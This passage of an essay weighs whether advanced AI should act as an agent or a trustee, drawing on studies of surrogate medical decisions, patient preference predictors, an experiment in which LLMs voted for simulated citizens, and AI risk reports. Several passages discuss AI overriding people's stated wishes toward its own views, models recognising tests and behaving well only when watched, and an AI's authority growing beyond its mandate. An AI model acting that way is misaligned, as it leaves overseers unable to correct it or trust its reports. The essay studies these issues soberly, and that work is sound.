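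Boeglin considers a recovering gambler who relapses and asks an AI assistant to bet his daughter's college fund on the Super Bowl. Under the ordinary rules of agency, a human agent could warn him or resign, but generally could not override him unless he lacked capacity, and one relapse does not clearly show that. Many people would want the AI to do more, which makes a best-interests standard attractive.

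The instructions and intentions a trustee follows are mostly the settlor's, and the trustee applies a best interests standard to the beneficiary only within the settlor's terms. Boeglin counts trustees as a specialised kind of agent, which obscures whose wishes they follow.

Boeglin notes that in guardianship, a ward's best interests can outweigh her express wishes. Unlike Boeglin, the uniform guardianship act treats substituted judgment as a separate standard and puts it first. The guardian should decide as the ward would have decided, unless that would unreasonably harm her. The distinction matters for AI because a system could be very good at predicting what people would choose but unable to identify what is good for them. Boeglin assumes that AI should generally not act as a guardian, so he wants it to follow a user's instructions, read in context.

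### The pension vote under each standard

Suppose the town's pension AI estimates that ending its strategy will cut the members' pensions by 3 per cent. The members voted for it to stop but gave no details.

If the AI follows express instructions, it stops, and a literal reading of the order might even require it to sell everything that afternoon at whatever price buyers offer. An AI that infers the members' intentions would avoid such a sale. The members voted because nobody could check the strategy, so they presumably want to get out without a needless loss. The AI could sell over several weeks and move the money into investments that the auditor understands, or ask the members whether they would prefer that.

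The same standard also allows a worse argument, that because the members joined the pension fund to have good pensions and the strategy provides them, they do not really want to stop it. Someone could set aside almost any order this way by appealing to a general enough purpose. An agent could not rely on this argument, because the vote is strong evidence that the members do not want her to carry on.

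Substituted judgment is meant for people who cannot decide, and the members have just decided. An AI might still ask how they would vote if they understood the strategy as well as it does. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, proposed something similar in 2004 under the name "extrapolated volition", meaning what people would want if they knew more and had longer to think. The members might then vote to continue, but they voted to stop because they could not understand the strategy, and imagining that they can disregards the reason for their vote. Medical surrogates imagine the patient able to think again and informed by a doctor in the ordinary way, but they do not imagine him with a doctor's knowledge of medicine.

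An AI that followed best interests would probably continue, since 3 per cent of a pension is a significant sum. It would first have to decide how much peace of mind is worth to a retired teacher, and whether being able to leave an investment she distrusts is one of her interests. It would also have to rely on its own 3 per cent estimate, which no one else can check. If the AI were a trustee, the fund's terms might determine whether it continues. They would favour continuing if they required the highest expected pension, and stopping if they required investments an auditor can assess.

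The further the AI departs from what the members said, the more its decision depends on its own estimates. This matters because representatives are not good at estimating what other people want.

### How well relatives predict a patient's choice

To test how well families can predict a patient's wishes, researchers ask patients which treatments they would want in imagined situations and separately ask a relative to predict the answers. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, reproduce one of these questions. A stroke has left you in a coma and on a breathing machine, and after a few months your doctor thinks you are unlikely to wake up. Would you want the doctor to try to revive you if your heart stopped?

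Shalowitz and colleagues combined sixteen such studies in a systematic review, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006). The studies covered 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, 151 scenarios and 19,526 paired answers. Surrogates predicted the patient's choice correctly 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates chosen by patients were no more accurate than next of kin chosen by default, and discussing the patient's preferences beforehand did not improve accuracy.

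Other evidence is more mixed on whether discussion helps. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review, found that average agreement ranged from 33 to 100 per cent between studies, with a median of 71 per cent. In one small study it covers, predictions were considerably better when the fifty pairs had talked beforehand. Talking probably helps sometimes, but people who discuss dying in general terms may not cover the question that a doctor eventually asks.

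The 68 per cent figure can also make surrogates look better than they are. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, 200 patients said whether they would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke, and their surrogates predicted the answer correctly 96 per cent of the time. But 97.5 per cent of the patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who said "yes" for everyone would have done slightly better. Kappa, a measure that corrects for this, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. In this study it was 0.18. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* goes too far, however, when it describes surrogates as no more reliable than chance, which the 2006 review does not show.

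Shalowitz and colleagues compared surrogates with a rule based on opinion surveys. The rule predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate. In the scenarios where they could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5 per cent of the time and the surrogates 78.4 per cent. Shalowitz and colleagues think both did better than 68 per cent because these scenarios were easier. On average, knowing the patient gave surrogates no advantage over a rule that ignores who the patient is. Surrogates may still have been right about some patients the rule got wrong, especially those with unusual wishes.

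All these studies compare a prediction with what a healthy or at least competent person says about an imagined illness. According to a review that *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites, about 30 per cent of patients later change such preferences unpredictably. So even a perfect record of what someone said last year would fairly often be wrong about what he wants now.

Some surrogates do not try to predict what the patient would choose. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* reports a study, mostly of educated white American women, in which 78 per cent of surrogates gave more attention to the patient's well-being than to the patient's preferences. This suggests that real decisions match patients' wishes even less often than the experiments imply. It cannot explain the 68 per cent figure, because researchers had told the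 surrogates in those experiments to predict the patient's choice.

### A predictor for one patient

In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more elaborate version of the survey rule. Their patient preference predictor would use large surveys to estimate a patient's wishes from facts such as age, religion and education. Critics replied that even an accurate estimate fails to respect the patient, because it is based on what similar people want and ignores the patient's own reasons.

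*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) tries to meet this objection with a predictor called the P4. It would be a large language model further trained on material by or about one patient. When the patient could no longer decide, his doctors and family would use the model to predict what he would have chosen. The P4 is meant to support surrogates, who might also find some comfort in a prediction based on the patient's own words.

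Two years later, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) answered their critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. They concede that a model's answer can depend on how someone phrases the question, but point out that human answers do too. That is true, though a family would soon stop consulting a relative whose view on life support changed with how politely they asked. Other critics doubt that a model can understand a patient's reasons. Earp and colleagues reply that this depends on what "understand" means. They agree that a P4 would probably lack understanding if that requires a conscious sense of grasping something.

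Any prediction is also hard to check. The patient cannot confirm it, and if he recovers, the illness may have changed what he wants. Earp and colleagues accept this and propose testing a P4 the way relatives are tested, by comparing its predictions with competent people's answers to imagined cases.

*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that if a patient's emails and posts contain good evidence of what he would want, someone can read them without training a model to imitate him, and if they don't, the model has nothing relevant to learn from. But many patients have probably left thousands of messages that bear on the question only indirectly, and a model might find a pattern in them that no relative has time to look for. The family would have trouble checking that pattern, though. A passage in which a patient describes his mother's last month on a ventilator is better evidence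 than a percentage from a model, because the family can read it and argue about it.

Nobody has yet reported a test of a complete P4 on real patients. Earp and colleagues had not finished their own prototype when they wrote in April 2026. The closest study is *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), by two of their critics, Starke and Jox, and co-workers. It used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic facts, another added information likely to be in medical records, and a third added personal preferences. All three did better than the participants' partners, with accuracy of up to 70.6 per cent. These were statistical models trained on survey answers, not language models trained on a person's writing.

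Language models have reached similar figures on simulated patients. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-4 a patient's answers to 28 questions about cancer treatment and asked it to predict 20 more. It was right about 70 per cent of the time. In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026), the same group asked GPT-4 to predict patients' choices between donor kidneys. It predicted 75.5 per cent correctly after seeing one earlier choice by the same patient, and 80 per cent after seeing five. In both studies, the researchers generated the patients statistically from real survey responses, so the results may not carry over to people who contradict themselves.

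Results with real people are less encouraging. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested whether language models could learn individuals' moral views about who should receive a kidney. Showing a model twenty of a person's past decisions produced little or no consistent improvement in its predictions. A small neural network trained on the same twenty decisions was about 82 per cent accurate when respondents had to choose, and 76 per cent when they could say they were undecided. The examples therefore contained enough information for predictions this accurate, but the language models failed to use it.

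The amount of personal data may also matter less than expected. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) gave language models the answers of more than 2,000 people to over 500 questions and asked the models to predict the same people's other answers. Accuracy averaged about 72 per cent, or 88 per cent of the rate at which people repeated their own earlier answers when asked again. This implies that people repeated their answers only about 82 per cent of the time.

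Predictors may therefore come to outperform husbands and wives at predicting patients' wishes without being accurate enough to decide alone. Experienced surrogates seem to see them this way. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 surrogates. Of these, 21 liked the idea, although a recurring view was that surrogates should control how the prediction is used. Some feared that hospitals would use it to refuse expensive care. The other five would not use a predictor, because they decided by the patient's best interests.

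A predictor is much less useful for people who can speak for themselves. Even if the pension AI could forecast the members' vote with 80 per cent accuracy, it would do better to count the actual votes.

### Burke's trustee and the law's

Political theorists use the word "trustee" in a different sense, for a politician who follows his own judgment. They call one who votes as his constituents would a "delegate". Edmund Burke argued for the first kind in November 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol, who had just elected him to Parliament, that "your representative owes you, not his industry only, but his judgment", and that a representative who gave up his judgment to their opinion would be betraying them.

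A delegate is much like an agent, but Burke's trustee has much more freedom than a legal trustee. No settlor writes terms for him, so he must decide what he is supposed to achieve as well as how. He may also put the nation's interest before Bristol's, whereas a legal trustee who spent a child's inheritance for the good of the country would have to pay it back. No court reviews whether a member of Parliament voted for a proper purpose. The voters' remedy is to replace him, and by 1780 Burke was so unpopular in Bristol that he gave up the contest for his seat. The beneficiary of a legal trust usually can't vote on who the trustee is, but he can demand accounts and sue.

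An AI built to be a trustee in Burke's sense would use its own judgment about what is good for people, with no settlor's terms or regular elections to constrain it.

### An experiment with simulated voters

In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested how language models vote when asked to act in each of these political roles. They had GPT-4o write biographies of a hundred imaginary Americans: 39 Democrats, 36 Republicans and 25 independents, with varied ages, incomes and religions. The models then voted on each person's behalf on fifteen issues. Ten were contested, including immigration, abortion, the minimum wage and a government pension for everyone over 65. Experts largely agree on the other five: carbon emissions, genetically modified food, free trade, fluoride in water and vaccination. The researchers also presented each proposal in a reversed form to see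 whether the wording affected the vote.

In the delegate role, the model predicted how the person would vote. In the trustee role, it gave no direct vote. It scored how good a "yes" and a "no" would each be for that person, from 0 to 100, and a formula picked the option with the higher total. Fulay and colleagues used two formulas. The first takes scores *u*₀ to *u*₅ for six successive five-year periods and gives later periods less weight:

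*U* = *u*₀ + *du*₁ + *d*²*u*₂ + *d*³*u*₃ + *d*⁴*u*₄ + *d*⁵*u*₅

If *d* is 1, a benefit in thirty years counts as much as one today. If *d* is 0.5, a score of 80 in the last period adds only 2.5 to the total. The second formula needs just a short-term score *S* and a long-term score *L*, with a weight *w* between 0 and 1:

*U* = *wS* + (1 − *w*)*L*

One of the imaginary voters, Maria, is a Republican who looks after her elderly parents. On universal healthcare, Claude gave "yes" a score of 55 for the short term and 70 for the long term, and gave "no" 75 and 50. The trustee therefore votes "yes" if *w* is below 0.5 and "no" if *w* is above 0.5. As her delegate, the model voted "no" because of her views about government.

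For Margaret, a Republican in poor health who supports her family, the trustee votes "yes" on the universal pension whatever the weight *w* is, because GPT-4o scored "yes" at 85 and 90 and "no" at 50 and 40. The delegate voted "no" because Margaret believes in self-reliance. The reasoning behind the trustee's scores covers her income and health but omits that belief and what she thinks a government ought to do.

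Fulay and colleagues also asked each model for its own opinion of every proposal, without any voter in mind. On contested issues, these default opinions leaned liberal. The table gives the share of votes on these issues that matched the model's default.

| Model | As delegate | As trustee, weighted towards the long term |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
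| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

For example, average support for increasing immigration rose from 59 per cent among delegate votes to 92 per cent among trustee votes. The drift did not happen on every issue, since both Claude models moved away from their default on whether employers and universities may consider race and gender.

On the five issues where experts agree, the trustee votes mostly moved towards the experts' view. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75 per cent to almost 100 per cent. Agreement with experts rose by 17 percentage points for Claude Sonnet and by 4 for Claude Haiku, but fell for GPT-4o mini.

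The change was much larger for some voters than for others. On contested issues, Republicans' votes matched the model's default 19 per cent of the time under the delegate and nearly 62 per cent under the trustee, while the rate for Democrats fell from 92 to 86 per cent. The rate rose from 54 to 76 per cent for people earning under $50,000, and from 73 to 78 per cent for those earning over $100,000. A trustee of this kind would override conservative and poorer people most often, although the same groups also moved towards the experts on issues where there was a consensus.

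A more basic problem is that some models, acting as trustees, supported both a proposal and its opposite. GPT-4o mini cast 97 per cent of its votes for raising tariffs, but 100 per cent for keeping them low when the wording was reversed. It did the same with banning and allowing genetically modified food, and Claude Haiku came close. Fulay and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o mini is too weak to estimate people's interests reliably. The two larger models were more consistent, and newer models may well be more consistent still. But the larger models also had bigger gaps between their votes as delegates and as trustees, so greater ability may not remove the drift towards a model's own views.

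On the issues with an expert consensus, the models' default opinions already agreed with the experts, apart from one inconsistent answer by Claude Sonnet about modified food, so moving towards the experts was almost the same as moving towards the model's own opinion. The trustee role may have made the models reason better about people's welfare, or it may simply have let them vote as they liked, which did no harm where they happened to be right. Telling these explanations apart would require issues on which experts agree and the model is wrong.

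The voters were imaginary, so nobody could ask Margaret how she would vote or find out whether the pension helped her. Fulay and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest asking real people whether they would want a trustee once they understood the trade-off.

Of the four standards, the delegate comes closest to applying substituted judgment, since it predicts a choice that the person has not made. The trustee applies best interests. The experiment therefore gives a reason to worry about an AI that decides what is good for people on questions of value, but it reveals little about legal trustees, who have terms to follow. To test a model as a legal trustee, researchers would have to give it a settlor's written instructions and see whether it followed them even when it disagreed with them.

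## The argument for treating an advanced AI as a trustee

Even if a test showed that an AI could follow a settlor's terms, people would still need a reason to prefer a trustee to an agent. One possible argument has five steps:

1. An agent needs a principal who is able to exercise control.
2. To control someone's work, a person must be able to monitor and understand it.
3. With some AI, humans will be able to do neither.
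4. Trust law protects people who can do neither.
5. Humans should therefore hold such an AI to a trustee's standard instead of an agent's.

This argument is a reconstruction that no single author defends in full, and most of the writers behind its premises draw other conclusions. The first premise comes from the Restatement's definition of agency. The second is close to Kolt's remark that "effective monitoring is needed for a principal to exercise control over an agent". Kolt also makes much of the case for the third, and Conitzer gives a more extreme version in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*. The fourth rests on the trusts that courts enforce for infants and the unborn. Rost's *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) calls fiduciary theory the most hospitable framework for giving an AI limited authority, but explains why it may fail.

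None of the three proposes the fifth step. To address the weakness of agency, Kolt instead proposes making AI serve a wider range of interests, making it easier to track, and settling who is liable for the harm it does.

### What a principal needs in order to have control

The first premise is wrong as a statement of law. The Restatement's test is whether the principal has a right to control the agent. According to a comment that Kolt quotes, the principal's control will be incomplete in practice because "no agent is an automaton". The principal needs the legal capacity to give instructions, but the instructions don't have to be good, so a baker who cannot tell rye from wheat can still have a buying agent.

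The premise is more plausible as a claim about protection. Agency law relies heavily on the principal to keep her agent honest, and this works badly when she cannot tell good work from bad. If the agent cheats her in a deal over rye, for example, her right to give orders will not help, because she will not know that anything is wrong.

The second premise is also too strong. Kolt argues that a principal cannot correct misconduct without a thorough understanding and a detailed record of it. But people hire patent lawyers and structural engineers whose work they cannot fully check, so some control must be possible with partial understanding.

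The surgeon's patient is not legally his principal, but she shows how little a person needs to understand about an expert's work to have some control over it. She cannot tell him how to operate, but she can refuse the operation, ask for another surgeon, or change her mind on the morning of the surgery. To use these powers sensibly, she needs to know the main risks, how his earlier patients fared, and perhaps what a second surgeon thinks, but not how to stitch an artery.

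The members of the town's pension fund could likewise stop their AI without understanding its strategy. But they have no equivalent of a second surgeon to ask, so they would stop a good strategy as readily as a bad one. If the AI's estimate is right, stopping a good strategy would cost them 3 per cent of their pensions. This is a drawback of controlling an AI without understanding it, but it does not show that such control is impossible.

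The patient's case therefore narrows the argument. When humans no longer understand an AI's work, they have a reason to stop telling it how to do the work, but not a reason to give up the power to end the relationship, which a principal always has and a beneficiary usually lacks.

### Checking a proof without following it

Mathematics is a more direct challenge to the second premise, because a person can verify a proof without understanding it. Lean, introduced in 2013, is a programming language in which mathematicians can write a theorem and its proof. A program called the kernel then checks every step against fixed rules of logic, so nobody has to trust the proof's author, whether human or AI. *Lean* (de Moura, 2026) stresses that this kernel is small and that people can export a proof and check it independently.

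In 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked others to check a proof he still had small doubts about. A team led by Johan Commelin verified it using Lean, a program that checks proofs, with only minor corrections and without fully understanding it. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes Lean as an answer to a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, which exists because no researcher can personally check every result.

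AI has made that bottleneck much worse. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by one of its models. About 45 per cent came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. OpenAI has since retracted three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

Xena nevertheless warns readers to run some tests before relying on Lean code that an AI wrote, and reports that nobody has yet done so systematically for OpenAI's papers. One test is whether the code proves what the paper announces. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) reposted on Mastodon, Xena considers 290 OpenAI theorems that come with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper concerns Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been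 open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a lesser result from the same paper, and OpenAI never claimed otherwise.

Even after Lean accepts the code, someone must read the statement of the theorem and confirm that it matches the conjecture. This is usually much easier than following the proof, but it does take understanding.

Engineers might similarly prove that the pension AI's software can never borrow money, or never put more than 5 per cent of the fund into one company. Members would only need to understand the rule. Nobody could write a comparable statement for "this strategy is prudent", because prudence depends on how markets behave and how a careful investor would respond.

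Software could likewise check whether a trustee has followed many of the terms in a trust instrument that leave her no choice. Where she must use her judgment, there is no theorem to check. Machine-checked proofs therefore narrow the argument to work that nobody can define exactly in advance, which still includes much of what people want from a trustee.

### What humans might be unable to follow

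The case for the third premise begins with practical difficulties. Kolt divides the usual ways of governing agents into incentives, monitoring and enforcement, and thinks all three may fail with AI. A machine is hard to reward or punish, and incentives may address the wrong problem, since an AI often causes harm because it is incompetent at an unfamiliar task, not because it is disloyal. Enforcement is difficult partly because dismissing an AI could be very expensive once a business depends on it.

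Kolt expects highly capable AI to act too fast and on too large a scale for humans to monitor cheaply. Some decisions are hard to assess even when a human makes them. When an investment adviser picks a fund, for example, there may be no standard for judging the choice at the time. Kolt also cites Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, who see something close to a contradiction in relying on humans to monitor systems designed to outperform them.

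Much of the difficulty of monitoring an AI comes from cost and speed. Nobody could watch every trade the pension AI makes, but a team of experts might understand a single trade if they had a month to study it. If so, the pension's members could set limits in advance and have experts study a sample of trades, as a client might with a human trader.

Rost separates two reasons why humans might not understand an AI even if they had a month to study it. Its reasoning is opaque if they lack the tools to inspect it, and incomprehensible if they could inspect all of it and still not follow it. His example of opacity is COMPAS, a program that predicts whether an offender will commit another crime. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult it when sentencing if they received warnings about its limitations. Although the program was a simple statistical model, outsiders could not examine how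 it calculated its predictions because the developer claimed this as a trade secret.

Disclosure or better tools can fix opacity, and humans should try those before giving up a principal's powers. The third premise is much stronger if the AI's reasoning is incomprehensible. Rost expects it to be, because an AI that used only reasoning humans can follow would lose the advantage that made it worth having. He may be concluding this too quickly, since an AI can find a proof by a method no human could follow and still write the proof in a form that Lean, a proof checker, can verify.

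Conitzer considers an even larger gap by asking how humans could instruct a superintelligence, by which he means an AI about as far beyond us in ability as we are beyond ants. He assumes that the AI would obey, but he writes imaginary memoirs by humans who serve ants to show why instructing it would still be hard.

In one memoir, the humans do only tasks that ants understand, such as building bridges and spearing anteaters. When a disease kills many of the ants, the humans carry on building bridges. In another, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they farm anteaters and release them beside the colonies to have more to kill. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards. A third group of humans may use their own science but take only actions that ants would recognise. They lead infected ants away from the colony, but they may not use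 an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse.

The humans in the last memoir are allowed to do whatever the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences decides that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light, and engineers start building a spaceship. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has an answer, since ants that could understand space travel would be very different creatures.

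These stories support the third premise, but they make the conclusion harder to reach, because the ants would have as much trouble writing a trust instrument as giving orders. If the instrument mentions only what the ants understand, their trustees will let the colonies die of disease. If it tells the trustees to do whatever is good for ants, the Council decides everything. A settlor is in a worse position than a principal, because she usually cannot correct her instructions later. For an AI as far beyond humans as humans are beyond ants, this objection defeats the argument.

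Conitzer suspects that many researchers have weaker AI in mind. Such an AI might know every subject, but each only as well as a very talented person could after a lifetime of study, so humans could still contribute usefully with enough time and help. He finds this less realistic than an AI that is far ahead of humans in some respects, such as speed or engineering, and behind them in others. People could write sensible terms for at least some of the work of either kind of AI, so trusteeship remains possible.

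### Who does the understanding in a trust

Trust law can protect a baby because plenty of adults can understand what the baby's trustee did. A solicitor can read the accounts, an accountant can value the shares, and a judge can decide whether selling them was reasonable. The fourth premise therefore holds for babies, but it would not automatically hold for people whose trustee no one could understand.

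Rost argues more generally that theories of government assume "cognitive comparability", a rough similarity in mental ability between rulers and the people they govern. Nobody had reason to state this assumption because it had always been true. Kolt (2026) similarly notes in *Superintelligence and Law* that lawmakers did not develop existing law with superintelligent AI in mind.

Rost's example of oversight that works is a central bank. Its reasoning may be hard to follow, but the public can see whether inflation hit the target. Legislators, helped by staff economists, can question the bank's leaders, and politicians can replace them. When one of these checks is weak, the others still work. Rost argues that with an AI far more capable than its overseers, the checks would all weaken together, because each depends on humans who can independently judge the AI's performance. The town could appoint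 an auditor and an enforcer and let them complain to a court, but if none of the three could follow the strategy, together they would be little better than a single check.

He concludes that fiduciary theory is the most accommodating to AI but also the "most undermined" by such a gap in ability, because it assumes that the beneficiary can assess the fiduciary's performance and revoke her authority. This overstates what private trust law requires. A baby can be a beneficiary without being able to do either, although someone must be able to do both on the baby's behalf.

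Part of Rost's result follows from how he defines his terms. He calls a gap in ability "radical" when overseers can no longer evaluate the AI well enough for the usual checks to work, so the checks fail by definition when the gap is radical. The definition does not establish which AI will be that far ahead, or at which tasks.

People can sometimes judge an AI's results without understanding how it achieved them. Rost discusses the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do. They don't need to understand its reasoning, but they must be able to assess its record. An AI that forecasts floods would quickly build such a record, because anyone can see whether the river rose. The pension strategy would take longer to judge, because it might look excellent for fifteen years and fail in the sixteenth. Rost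 adds that a very capable AI could anticipate and influence the measures people use to assess it, so the flood record is safest if someone other than the AI measures the river.

In intermediate cases, the beneficiaries cannot judge an AI but someone else can. A retired firefighter may be unable to assess any investment strategy, but a national pensions regulator with good analysts might be able to assess the AI's. The fourth premise is then true, and a trustee's duties would protect the firefighter if the regulator enforced them. If nobody can judge the AI's reasoning or its results, the premise is false and the argument fails.

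### Choosing a trustworthy trustee

A settlor usually chooses a trustee she has reason to trust. A grandmother might pick a friend she has known for forty years, or a bank with a licence and a long record. A good choice reduces the need for supervision later. If people could choose an AI trustee with similar confidence, it would matter less that nobody could follow its work.

Developers have begun to publish evidence that could inform such a choice. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses misalignment, meaning that an AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. It calls severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has not noticed "very unlikely", but lists among its limitations the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. A model might behave well when it recognises a test, just as a human trustee might when she knows that someone is checking.

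In October, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an outside assessment titled *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. They thought so mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

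The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

The argument for trusteeship concerns AI that is too capable to monitor, so limited ability is no protection against it. If a trustee is safe only because he has not yet learned how to move money, the settlor will not be reassured for long. Limited ability may not protect people from current models for much longer either. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the danger of AI speeding up AI research. Anthropic gave METR much fuller access for this review. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning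 threshold.

A settlor also chooses one trustee, who remains more or less the same person, whereas each new AI model is a new candidate for the role. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk from the company's models of summer 2025 to be "very low, but not fully negligible". That judgment was useful evidence about those models but much weaker evidence about their successors.

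In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that nobody has an established way to measure whether powerful AI might try to undermine human control. A good score on a company's alignment tests may mean only that training taught the model to do well on them.

It may eventually become easier to choose an AI trustee than a human one. Researchers can observe how an AI responds to ten thousand temptations, which nobody can do with a prospective human trustee, and the results apply to every copy. The lack of evidence therefore limits the argument to AI whose trustworthiness people can establish, but does not refute it. People cannot yet establish this for very capable systems. An untrustworthy AI would also be a bad agent, but a principal could reasonably appoint an AI on weaker evidence than a settlor should accept, because she could dismiss it on a suspicion.

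### Authority that outlasts ability

Even if the AI is trustworthy and the enforcer is competent, the first four premises do not show that people should give up a principal's powers. The argument also needs the premise that ill-informed orders would do more harm than an AI that takes no orders. Trust law does not supply that premise, since a settlor may keep the power to revoke the trust. Several rival proposals would let humans keep more control than an ordinary trust gives a beneficiary.

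A durable power of attorney remains valid after the principal loses capacity. A woman of seventy can sign a document that lets her daughter manage her money, limits what the daughter may do, and stays in force if the mother develops dementia. The daughter is then an agent for a principal who cannot exercise control, which is another exception to the first premise.

People could give an AI a standing authority of this kind while they still understand most of what it does. The document would state whom the AI serves and what it must never do, and would stay in force as the AI became harder to follow. The advantage over an irrevocable trust is that someone who signs a durable power can revoke it while she has capacity, and people do not lose capacity because an AI has become smarter than they are. The pension members could revoke the AI's authority on the day of their vote without persuading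 a court.

Once the mother has dementia, however, the daughter's position is much like a trustee's. She takes no orders, and her mother is protected by the terms of the document, the daughter's duties, and relatives or officials who can go to court. Her brother can see that she sold the house to her own husband at half its value. If he could not tell a fair sale from a theft, his mother would be as exposed under the durable power as under a trust. The durable power preserves the right to stop the daughter, but people still need some other way to know when to use that right.

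AI might help with that by monitoring other AI, which Kolt thinks is promising but potentially dangerous. It could work if spotting a problem is easier than doing the job, as checking a proof is easier than finding one. A second AI might detect that the pension strategy would lose everything in a market crash, and explain the danger in a sentence the members understood. They could then go on acting as principals, and the third premise would be false for this fund. But a monitor can be mistaken or disloyal, and Kolt warns that if people come to rely on such monitors, a failure could do widespread and lasting damage. If nobody could judge the monitor either, the members would depend on two AI systems they did not understand. Monitoring would be equally useful to the enforcer of a trust, so its success would not show whether agency or trusteeship is better.

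### Electing the trustee

Many AI systems serve large groups whose members disagree. Jackson, who is writing about public officials rather than AI, thinks corporate law is a better model for such cases than agency or trust. A company's directors run the business. Shareholders ordinarily cannot tell them what to do from day to day, but can vote them out and inspect some of the company's records. Courts mostly leave business decisions alone but act against self-dealing, waste and interference with the vote.

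Jackson argues that a judge who enforces a fiduciary duty to a diverse public has to take a side in its political disputes. She imagines a prosecutor who wins an election by promising to pursue white-collar crime, to make up for years in which prosecutors concentrated on property crimes by minorities. A court with a different idea of impartiality could hold that the prosecutor had breached her duty to the public, and so overrule the voters who elected her.

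Under the corporate model, the pension members might vote every two years on whether to keep the AI, replace it with another, or return to a human manager. A majority could dismiss it, whereas under the rule in *Saunders* beneficiaries must all agree to end a trust. Between votes, the AI would owe the members a trustee's loyalty but would not have to take instructions from thousands of people.

Shareholders, however, have help that the members would lack. Analysts study the company, its share price is a rough public indication of what investors think of the management, and a shareholder who loses confidence can sell. Pension members usually cannot leave so easily, and might have little to go on except past returns and whatever the AI told them. They might therefore re-elect a reckless AI after ten good years or dismiss a careful one after a bad year.

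Elections therefore give a group a workable way to act on its doubts, though they do not solve the problem of monitoring. Trusteeship with elections would be better for the pension fund than the version in the argument's conclusion, which gives the members no vote.

### Agency for some tasks and trusteeship for others

One AI can do many jobs, and humans may be able to judge its decisions in only some of them. A mixed design would make the AI an agent in those jobs and a trustee in the rest, but a trustee's duties give little protection where nobody can assess the results. Rost suggests confining an AI's authority to areas where humans can assess outcomes, which implies that some tasks should go to neither an AI agent nor an AI trustee.

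| What humans can judge | Example from the pension fund | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Each decision | Changing a retiree's bank details | Agency: the AI follows instructions |
| Compliance with limits, and results over a reasonable time | Choosing among ordinary shares and bonds without borrowing | A trustee's duties and an enforcer, with a power to stop |
| Neither the decisions nor the results | A strategy whose risks no auditor can find | Advice only |

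The argument for trusteeship works best for the case in the second row. A clerk could not usefully instruct the AI on every purchase, but an enforcer could check whether the AI stayed within its limits, compare the fees and results with those of similar funds, and test whether it favours its developer's customers.

It would be hard to keep an AI within the authority it was given for each task. Rost describes three ways in which that authority could grow. Legislators who see the AI perform well may give it more work, and each extension may be sensible on its own. In an emergency, people may let it exceed its mandate and approve this afterwards because it worked. The boundaries between subjects are also vague, so an AI could often argue with good reason that a neighbouring matter affects its task. The pension AI, for example, might correctly point out that the town's hiring policy affects the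 fund. Humans should set the limits of the mandate, because limits the AI set for itself would not constrain it much. Rost's model of limited AI authority would also require people to renew the arrangement at regular intervals.

Another difficulty is that humans would have to forgo the strategies in the third row, which may include some of the best ones. A rule against using them would resemble the rule that stopped Conitzer's humans from giving the ants an antifungal drug. The AI could still advise, but people who cannot judge its advice could only decide whether to trust it, and might end up following it every time. The pension members can afford to lose 3 per cent in exchange for a fund that their auditor understands. A government facing an epidemic might find that the same caution does too much harm, and would then have to rely on an AI that nobody could check.

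## When an AI should defer to a human who may be wrong

An agent has to stop when her principal tells her to, even if stopping is foolish. A trustee who is told to stop may have to carry on, because the terms of the trust bind her until a court removes her or someone stops her using a power granted by those terms.

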